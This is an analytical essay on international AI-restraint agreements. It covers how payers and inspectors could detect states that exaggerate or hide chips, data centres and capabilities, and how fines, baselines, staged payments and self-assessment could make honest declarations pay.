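Large AI projects employ many people who could reveal the truth about them. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors listed in papers on three models and found 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. The lists leave out many others who might notice a violation, such as builders and maintenance staff. Inspectors could interview employees or offer rewards for reporting violations. Neither method depends on new technology, so inspectors could begin fairly soon.

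Insiders could expose exaggeration too, but most proposals would encourage them to report violations, and a state that exaggerated its programme before signing might not have violated anything. A payer worried about exaggeration would have to ensure that false claims about capacity also counted as a reportable offence. Nobody knows how well insider reporting would work against a government that chose its staff carefully. AI could also make it less effective by reducing the number of people a project needs.

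MIRI's draft would limit computing and also prohibit some kinds of research, relying partly on interviews and whistleblowers to enforce the research ban. Research is much easier to hide than a data centre, since it may involve only a few people and a small amount of code. A state can also easily exaggerate its research in general terms. If it claims to have a more efficient training method, it can prove this by using the method on a trusted cluster and letting inspectors measure the result, but such a test cannot show that it has no other methods.

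### Announced plans

None of the six layers would show whether a government intends to carry out a plan. Harack and colleagues exclude agreements about intentions from their study because other states cannot verify them. Inspectors can look for preparations such as contracts and chip orders, but these already exist, so a state could also conceal them.

Honest plans can also fall behind. In January 2025 President Trump announced Stargate, a $500 billion project by OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and the investment company MGX to build AI infrastructure in the United States. Dodge and Hochberg wrote in July 2026 that spending was well behind the announcement. They give no figure and disclose that an AI model largely wrote that part of their article, so it is weak evidence of the size of the shortfall. A shortfall would not show that the companies had exaggerated, because projects of this size take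 years and shortages of money or power can delay them.

A payer that had used the $500 billion as a baseline would have overpaid whether the companies were bluffing or sincerely too optimistic.

### Which checks could inspectors use first?

The estimates of readiness below come from Baker, Harack, Scher and Thiergart and their colleagues, and from Koopmanschap and Barten. These researchers mostly considered concealment, so the judgements about overstatement extend their work.

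| Part of the programme | Could a state overstate it? | Could a state conceal it? | Main checks | What they establish | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Yes, with fake or borrowed chips | Yes, especially those already sold | Counts and samples | Correctness | Possible now, with access |
| | | | Tracking from the factory | Both, for new chips | Feasible, but not in place |
| Data centres and power | Yes, with empty or idle sites | Yes, especially small sites | Satellite images | Some completeness, for large sites | In use now |
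| | | | Site visits and power meters | Correctness | Visits possible now; precise meters need work |
| Training runs | Yes, with invented or inflated records | Yes | Repeating samples of the work | Correctness | Needs research |
| | | | Accounting for chip use or traffic | Completeness, at declared sites only | Needs research |
| Models' abilities | Yes, with copied models or training for the test | Yes, with deliberately poor results | Secure tests, with training records | Correctness of high scores | Early trials |
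| Researchers and methods | Yes | Yes | Interviews and whistleblowers | Some of both | Possible soon; reliability unknown |
| Plans | Yes, very easily | Only contracts, sites and other preparations | Contracts and site visits | Neither, as to intent | Possible now |

In the clearest overall forecast, Harack and colleagues conclude that states could not verify rules on data centre computing today, but could after five years of serious effort. Monitoring devices outside the AI chips might take only several months to design, build and install. New security features inside the chips would take several years, because companies would have to redesign the chips and then replace many of those in use. Scher and Thiergart also expect most technical methods to need years of development, but think states could often make up for missing technology by giving inspectors more physical access.

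These forecasts depend on political will that governments have not yet shown, and they cover declared data centres better than hidden ones. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight sets of proposals and found that they focused more on controlling known chips than on controlling new ones or finding hidden ones. This is a weakness in a system meant to prevent secret work, but less of a weakness for a payer worried about exaggeration, because most false claims about existing capacity concern things a state is willing to show.

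### When better monitoring leads to less access

Better technology may not lead to better inspections if it makes states more afraid of spying. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance and let each other monitor them. The records needed for this could also show how quickly a country can mobilise its chips, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do military work. AI makes it easier to draw such conclusions from apparently harmless data. A government also has to worry that a rival might store the data and learn more from it later.

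Daley expects these fears to grow in a cycle. A government that fears spying releases less data, so its rival is less certain that the government is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the rival country use this uncertainty to demand stronger proof, which requires more access and increases the first government's fear of spying.

Better inspection software could make a violation harder to find if it led a country to close sites to inspectors. Suppose inspectors can enter all 100 of a country's data centres and have a 50 per cent chance of recognising a violation at the site where it occurs. New software raises that chance to 70 per cent, but the country responds by closing 40 sites to inspectors. If the violation is equally likely to be at any site, the overall chance of finding it falls from 50 to 42 per cent. It would be lower still if the country chose which sites to close in order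 to hide the violation.

Daley's main evidence is the history of negotiations over a nuclear test ban. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt and how much spying each side could accept, not scientific calculations. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests, the ones that needed inspections. This supports the claim that governments may reject useful monitoring because of what else it reveals. It does not show that an improvement in monitoring made either government reduce access, so the full cycle remains a plausible prediction for AI.

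To slow the cycle, Daley proposes a requirement called *filterability*. Inspectors' equipment should separate evidence of compliance from everything else, and the inspected state should be able to check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks in six limited verification tasks, but nobody has shown that this would work against a hostile state across a whole agreement.

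A state that had exaggerated its programme could refuse inspections and claim that it feared spying. The payer would find this claim hard to disprove, because an honest state with real secrets would give the same reason.

### Could the critics be right that verification is impossible?

Some critics think no technical improvement would be enough. Dodge and Hochberg argue that meaningful verification is "almost impossible against an adversary regime", because the same model can switch from drafting a legal document to helping with a cyberattack with no change that an inspector could see. They also expect China to cheat on any agreement. R Street's *AI Dialogue with China* argues that a programme obeying a treaty would be indistinguishable from one breaking it. Naval treaties could limit the tonnage of battleships, but R Street sees no equivalent measure for AI.

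The critics have a strong case where an agreement tries to limit what people do with a model or what it can do. Harack and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about AI in weapons, where they expect verification to remain limited even after five years of work. The critics' case is weaker for large training runs, which need thousands of chips and a lot of power. A chip count is a rough substitute for tonnage, since it measures the means of making a model and is a poor guide to how good the model will be.

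Dodge and Hochberg also say that computing capacity is not "amenable to inspections or ceilings", but they want strict controls on chips, including those already sold. Enforcing those controls would require some of the same knowledge about where chips are that inspectors would need. Dodge and Hochberg could reply that the United States and its allies control the supply of chips and could enforce controls without China's co-operation, which inspections would require. That is a real advantage, although the smuggling cases show that sellers can lose track of chips too.

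Inspectors may still be able to check some claims even if the critics are right about hidden work. For example, they might be able to show that a smaller country's data centre is half empty without being able to show that China has no secret data centre. An agreement would then do more to prevent overpayment for exaggerated programmes than to protect anyone from secret AI work.

### Does cheaper AI make weak states more believable?

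The cost of copying an AI capability tends to fall after somebody has demonstrated it, because chips and algorithms improve and knowledge spreads. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, models how this affects attempts to keep dangerous capabilities away from people who might misuse them. Each actor compares the value of a capability with the cost of acquiring it. As the cost falls, more actors want the capability, so there are more of them to monitor. Export controls can raise the cost, but they delay acquisition only for a limited time. The study does not cover payment for restraint, but the same comparison of value and cost determines a state's outside option, which is what it could get by refusing the payment.

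Suppose ten states value a capability at $1 billion, $2 billion and so on up to $10 billion. If acquiring it costs $8 billion, only two states would gain from it. The one that values it at $9 billion would need $1 billion to give it up, and the one that values it at $10 billion would need $2 billion, so the total price of restraint is $3 billion. If the cost falls to $3 billion, seven states would gain. Their prices range from $1 billion to $7 billion and add up to $28 billion.

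Cheaper entry therefore makes a threat to build more believable, because seven of the ten states would carry it out instead of two. It also makes bluffing easier. The state that values the capability at $2 billion would not build it at either cost. To ask for $1 billion, it would have to pass for a state that values the capability at $9 billion when the cost is $8 billion, but only $4 billion when the cost is $3 billion. Inspectors could not detect this bluff by counting chips, because the state would be lying about how much it wants the capability.

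Lower costs may also make each state's restraint less valuable to the buyer. If the buyer wants to keep a capability from every state, paying one state achieves little when six others can afford it. Each refusal still has some value if every additional owner adds a separate risk of an accident or misuse. But a state could take a single payment and acquire the capability later, when the cost had fallen further. A series of payments that stopped if the state broke its promise would therefore buy more restraint.

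The argument applies to copying what others have already done. As costs fall, a government's claim that it could reproduce last year's best model becomes more believable. A claim that it will soon compete with the leading developers does not, because the frontier has moved on and may still require a huge cluster. A buyer could ask a government to prove the first claim by training such a model, but the government would then have the capability that the buyer wanted to pay it not to acquire.

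## How can payment and inspection be arranged so that neither lie pays?

A payer can make exaggeration and hiding unprofitable only by penalising both. In the earlier example, the states with 20 and 100 units both declare 50 when nobody inspects them. They receive 2 for each unit they declare and lose 3 for each declared unit above 50. The large state therefore gains 1 for each unit it hides, and the small state gains 2 for each unit it invents.

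Honesty is therefore the better choice for both states only if the large state expects to lose more than 1 for each unit it hides and the small state expects to lose more than 2 for each unit it claims but does not have.

| Lies with a large enough expected penalty | Small state declares | Large state declares | Payer spends | Units removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 50 | 50 | 200 | 0 |
| Hiding only | 50 | 100 | 300 | 50 |
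| Exaggeration only | 20 | 50 | 140 | 0 |
| Both | 20 | 100 | 240 | 50 |

A completeness check alone corrects only the large state's lie. The payer gets the 50 units it wanted but still overpays the small state by 60.

Because inspectors will miss some lies, fines have to be higher. If inspectors find a hidden unit one time in ten, the fine for hiding it has to be more than 10. If they notice a missing unit half the time, the fine for that has to be more than 4. Inspectors need not check every declaration. *Costly Verification in Collective Decisions* (2019) analyses a decision-maker who can check people's claims at a cost, and finds that the best rule is to check only as often as needed to keep people honest. With a fine of 10 for each missing unit, inspectors could limit full checks to a little over a fifth of declarations, chosen at random.

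### Who would collect the fines?

*Probabilistic Verification for Obviously Strategyproof Mechanisms* (2018) points out that much of the theory assumes fines large enough to make any detected lie very costly. Governments are hard to fine, and a payer's most reliable sanction is to stop paying. Suppose a state that is caught lying loses its whole payment and nothing else. The small state gets 40 by being honest and 100 by lying if it isn't caught, so inspectors need more than a 60 per cent chance of catching it to deter it. The large state ends up with 50 by being honest and 100 by lying if it isn't caught, so they need more than a 50 per cent chance. Inspectors might reach 60 per cent by counting declared chips, but they would struggle to reach 50 per cent by searching for hidden ones.

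Evidence of hiding may also be too imprecise to set the size of a fine. A brief by the policy institute IGSD (2024) cites an estimate by the Montreal Protocol's scientific panel that unreported HFC-23 emissions from China made up between 18 and 55 per cent of the global gap between measured and reported emissions from 2015 to 2022. A fine based on the higher figure would be about three times as large as one based on the lower.

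Governments that are unsure of their own totals present a further problem, since a heavy fine for hidden units leads them to pad their declarations. The payer can correct this by also raising the fine for missing units. If *b* is what the state gains by declaring one more unit, it will declare its best guess when

fine for a missing unit = fine for a hidden unit + 2*b*.

Below the limit, *b* is 2, so the fine for a missing unit should be 4 higher than the fine for a hidden one. Above the limit, *b* is −1, so the fine for a missing unit should be 2 lower, and no single pair of fines suits both states. With expected fines of 6 for hidden units and 10 for missing ones, the small state would declare its best guess, but a large state that knew only that it had between 90 and 110 units would declare about 96 instead of its best guess of 100. A payer could set different fines above and below the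 limit, or accept an error of about 4 units.

### One declaration for payment and limits

If the same declaration determined payments and limits, a state could not collect money for a plan to own 500 units while declaring a stock of 50. Some tax reformers have proposed a similar rule for the profits companies report to investors and to the tax authority. Hanlon (2021), in *The Possible Weakening of Financial Accounting from Tax Reforms*, quotes the journalist Alan Murray, who argued that if the two reports were brought closer together, executives who exaggerated profits would pay more tax and those who understated them would "suffer with the shareholders".

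Hanlon thinks that if companies had to use a single measure of profit for both tax and investors, they would understate their profits, which would deprive investors of information. Governments would also want more control over how companies calculate profits, and would face more lobbying about it. *An unintended consequence of book-tax conformity* (Hanlon, Maydew and Shevlin, 2008) studied firms that had to adopt a tax method closer to the one they used for investors. Their reported earnings became less informative compared with those of other firms. *Book-Tax Conformity for Corporate Income*, a review by Hanlon and Shevlin, concluded that a single measure was also unlikely to reduce tax sheltering.

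A single declaration stops a state from giving two different accounts, but the two states in the example show that penalties are still needed to make the one account true. It would also lead states to argue about what to count. Those below the limit would want old chips to count in full, while those above it would want to exclude them.

The main drawback is that a declaration inspectors can check has to leave out most plans. A state with 20 units and a fully financed plan to build 180 more would receive only 40. It might reasonably refuse to join and build the 180 units instead. The payer could count chips that a state had paid for but not yet received, although this would reward states for rushing to place orders.

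### A baseline from before the offer

If the payer counts only what a state owned before the offer, the state has no reason to build in order to sell. Under this early baseline, the small state that bought 30 units when the price rose to 4 would have earned nothing from them.

The Kigali Amendment shows the disadvantages of both late and early baselines. Countries adopted it in 2016 to phase down hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), the group of gases that includes HFC-23, according to NOAA's *Twenty Questions* (2022). A summary of its schedule, *Kigali Amendment*, defines a developing country's baseline as its average HFC consumption in 2020 to 2022, or 2024 to 2026 for a second group, plus 65 per cent of its HCFC baseline. The HFC averages cover years after the deal, so a country could raise its future limit by consuming more HFCs in those years, though the formula alone does not show that any country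 did.

The HCFC part of the baseline uses figures from 2009 and 2010, which nobody could inflate after the deal but which are now out of date. Many developing countries have since cut their HCFC use quickly with money from the Multilateral Fund. The International Climate Initiative's *The 'HCFC adder' in the Kigali Amendment baseline calculation* (2021) says this has left those countries with severely overestimated baselines.

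With AI, an old baseline would more often be too low. A state that owned 20 units at the baseline date and had since built up to 60 for its own reasons would be paid for only 20. The payer could make exceptions for growth that a state had registered before the offer. The ozone treaty's funding rules offer a precedent. According to UNEP, some companies that switched to HFCs after the Kigali Amendment are still eligible for money because they switched under plans the treaty's fund had already approved.

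The baseline date has to come before governments first expect payment, which may be well before a formal offer. Proposals to pay for restraint have already been published, so a government that takes them seriously has some reason to build now. But the earlier the baseline date, the more the payer has to rely on sales records, because inspectors cannot count the chips a country used to own.

### Count first, then pay in stages

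Inspectors can count declared chips much faster than they can search a country for hidden ones, so a payer can insist on the count before paying. If it paid the small state first, it would have to recover 60 from a government that might already have spent the money.

Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, each state would have 120 days to register every group of chips with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, including locations and, where available, serial numbers. This would give inspectors a list to check. States would have to give 14 days' notice before moving chips and wait for approval, which would make it harder to borrow chips for a count. Broken chips would count as working until officials had certified their destruction, so a state could not remove chips from the count just by saying it had scrapped them. These rules are meant to prevent secret AI work, but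 they would also protect a payer from exaggeration.

The state risks revealing what it has before it receives any money. The payer could then lower its offer or walk away. To reassure the state, the payer could place the money with a third party required to release it if the count matched the declaration. The state would still have revealed its secrets if the count failed or the deal collapsed.

Inspectors can spend years looking for hidden work without settling whether any exists, so a payer that waited for proof that a state had declared everything might never pay. Paying in instalments lets the payer start after the count and hold back money while the search continues. Suppose it pays over ten years and stops permanently if it catches a state lying. The large state can hide 50 units and collect 10 a year until inspectors find them, or it can be honest and gain a net 50 over the decade.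 Ignoring interest, hiding stops being worthwhile when inspectors have about a 13 per cent chance of finding the units each year. If the payer could also recover everything it had already paid, a chance of about 7 per cent a year would be enough.

Recovering the money would probably require the state to leave a deposit abroad, because a government that had broken the agreement would be unlikely to return the money voluntarily. Instalments also expose the state to the risk that the payer will stop paying. If the large state surrendered all 50 units at the start, it would lose 150 and receive 20 a year, so it would be out of pocket until the eighth year. Surrendering 5 units a year would avoid this, but the payer would have to wait a decade for the full reduction.

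*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft, argues that neither lump-sum nor regular cash payments can keep a state out of an AI race unless someone can enforce the contract. It models a leader and a laggard competing to develop a transformative technology. If the leader pays a lump sum, the laggard can take the money and continue racing. If the leader pays regularly, it will stop paying once it is so far ahead that the laggard can no longer catch up. The laggard foresees this and refuses the deal.

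Stafford and Trager suggest that the leader could share some of its technology instead. The laggard would then stay close enough to resume the race, which would give the leader a continuing reason to keep its promise but would also preserve the threat that the deal was meant to remove. In their model, sharing can work even when neither side can monitor the other perfectly. But if near-term advances are valuable and the prize for winning is large, the leader makes a deal only with a laggard that is close behind. The basic model assumes that both sides know the size of the gap. If the leader were unsure of it, a weak state would have another reason to exaggerate its progress.

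### Amnesty for corrections

An agreement could make it safe for governments to admit mistakes and lies by waiving the fine for a state that corrects its declaration before inspectors find the error. A state that had declared too many units would still return the excess payment, and one that had declared too few would still surrender whatever the limit required. Scher and colleagues propose that states update their registers at least every 90 days, which would give states a regular chance to make corrections.

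Under an amnesty, a dishonest state might wait until inspectors are close and then confess. Suppose the large state faces a 10 per cent chance of discovery and a fine of 15 for each hidden unit. Its expected penalty is 1.5 per unit, more than the 1 it gains by hiding. If it could foresee half of the discoveries and confess in time, its expected penalty would fall to 0.75, less than it gains by hiding. The amnesty should therefore end for a site once inspectors have announced a visit there. A more generous amnesty in the first year would help governments that were still finding out what their companies owned.

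### Access without a fee

If inspectors have a standing right of access, a state cannot earn money by looking suspicious and then selling a visit. Governments would probably demand more for signing an agreement with such a right, but the price of access would no longer rise when satellites spotted a new tunnel.

Scher and colleagues' draft would require a state to open a suspected site within 24 hours of an inspection order. An executive council, initially made up of the United States and China, would issue the order by consensus. Each country could therefore veto inspections of its own sites, so the right to inspect would be weakest in the two countries with the largest programmes. Letting an inspection go ahead unless most members objected would strengthen that right, but both countries might refuse to sign such a rule.

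The draft also allows no more than 20 of these inspections a year in any country. A cap protects states from harassment, but it makes visits scarce. If a country had 40 equally suspicious sites and only one mattered, inspectors would have a 50 per cent chance of visiting it within a year. With 200 sites, the chance would be 10 per cent.

### Should inspectors tell the payer what they find?

If inspectors and payers shared their findings, they would expose a state that had given them different accounts. The ozone treaty keeps the two groups in contact. UNEP records that staff of the Multilateral Fund attended a meeting of the treaty's compliance committee. When atmospheric measurements revealed unexpected CFC-11 emissions, the Fund's executive committee took decisions in response, according to IGSD (2023).

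Confidentiality limits this exchange. In another document, UNEP describes an arrangement for giving the Fund detailed HCFC figures that countries had submitted without confidentiality requirements. Inspectors of AI programmes would see much more sensitive material, and a state that expected them to pass everything to its rivals would have a strong reason to keep them out. It might also fear that the payer would use the findings to offer less.

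Under Scher and colleagues' draft, inspectors who visit a suspected site may pass on only information relevant to the agreement. But the organisation that coordinates inspections must give the United States and China everything it receives or produces, unfiltered. The two governments would want this because neither would trust an outside body to judge the other. If they were also paying smaller states for restraint, they would see all the information the organisation held about the states they were paying.

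A fixed payment formula would reduce how much inspectors need to share with the payer. A payer that has agreed to pay 2 per unit needs to know how many units inspectors have confirmed and whether they have found others, but not the layout of a data centre or who its customers are. To catch a state that tells the payer one thing and inspectors another, the payer could give inspectors a record of what the state said during negotiations. The inspectors could then ask the state to explain any discrepancy between that record and its declaration, and tell the payer only whether they had resolved it.

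This arrangement seems better than either full sharing or complete separation, but it depends on trust in the inspectors. It could also make states say less during negotiations, since anything they said might reach the inspectors.

### Making states accept their own price

A fixed price per chip doesn't reflect how much a whole programme is worth to the state that owns it. *Self-assessment* is a way to discover that value. An owner declares what its property is worth, pays a charge based on that figure, and has to sell at that price if a buyer asks. Denmark once charged passing ships a toll on the declared value of their cargo, and the Crown could buy the cargo at that value. A merchant risked having to sell too cheaply if he declared too little, and paid a higher toll if he declared too much.

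Suppose a programme is worth 100 to a state, and the state thinks the payer is equally likely to value its restraint at anything from 0 to 200. The state names a price *v*, and the payer buys if its own valuation is at least that high. Whether or not the payer buys, the state owes a share *t* of the price as a charge. Its expected gain is

(*v* − 100)(1 − *v*/200) − *tv*,

which is highest when *v* = 150 − 100*t*. With no charge, the state asks for 150. With a charge of 70 per cent, it asks for only 80. It names its true value when the charge is 50 per cent, which is also the chance that the payer would buy at 100.

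An honest state would then owe 50 and make no profit on a sale, so it would not join without some other benefit. The payer could return the charge as a flat grant that did not depend on the declared price. To set the charge correctly, the payer would also have to know how likely the state thinks a purchase is.

From 1954 to 1977, Taiwan had a version of self-assessment for land in which owners' declared values determined their compensation if the government took the land. Chang's *Self-Assessment of Takings Compensation* found that most landowners declared less than the market value, and considered this rational. The formula predicts the same result if owners pay tax on the declared value and think a forced purchase is unlikely.

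The Taiwanese government could take the land, but no court could make a state sell an AI programme it had undervalued to reduce its charges. Scher and colleagues' draft lets a state withdraw with 12 months' notice if its supreme interests are at risk. A departing state would have to remove its large groups of chips or make them permanently unusable, but enforcing this could take sanctions or military action. Even after a forced sale, the country would keep its engineers and their knowledge.

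Self-assessment would work best for chips, which already have a market price. But the payer most needs help valuing what a programme adds to a country's security, and few governments would agree to sell that to a foreign buyer at a price they had declared earlier.

### Help as a test of competence

Technical assistance could show a payer how capable a state is. In *Scientific intelligence, nuclear assistance, and bargaining*, Spaniel (2022) asks why countries opposed to the spread of nuclear weapons give technical help to states that might build them. In Spaniel's model, assistance weakens the donor's bargaining position by shortening the time a state needs to build a weapon, but it also gives the donor a signal of how competent the state's nuclear experts are. The donor can then choose its other concessions more accurately, which is sometimes worth the lost bargaining strength.

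The signal can also mislead the donor into offering too little. Suppose a competent state wants 10 to give up its programme and an incompetent one wants 4. The donor thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the state is competent, and would lose 20 if a competent state refused its offer and built a weapon. Without further information, the donor offers 10 and either kind of state accepts.

Now suppose assistance gives a signal that is right nine times in ten. After a signal of incompetence, the chance that the state is competent falls to about 31 per cent, and the donor does better by offering 4. An incompetent state accepts, but a competent one refuses and builds. Overall, there is an 8 per cent chance that a competent state refuses and builds, compared with zero without assistance. The donor's average cost still falls from 10 to 9.72, so it would give the assistance if that cost less than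 0.28.

Spaniel's model concerns nuclear weapons, but someone paying a state for AI restraint could similarly lend it computing time and engineers and watch what its researchers achieved. A state that had exaggerated its abilities would struggle to perform well under observation. A capable state might underperform on purpose if a good result also meant tighter limits or more inspections, so the test would be most informative if the payer promised to use the result only to set the price. The loan would still leave the state more capable than before, and if the deal failed, the payer would have helped to build the programme it wanted to stop.
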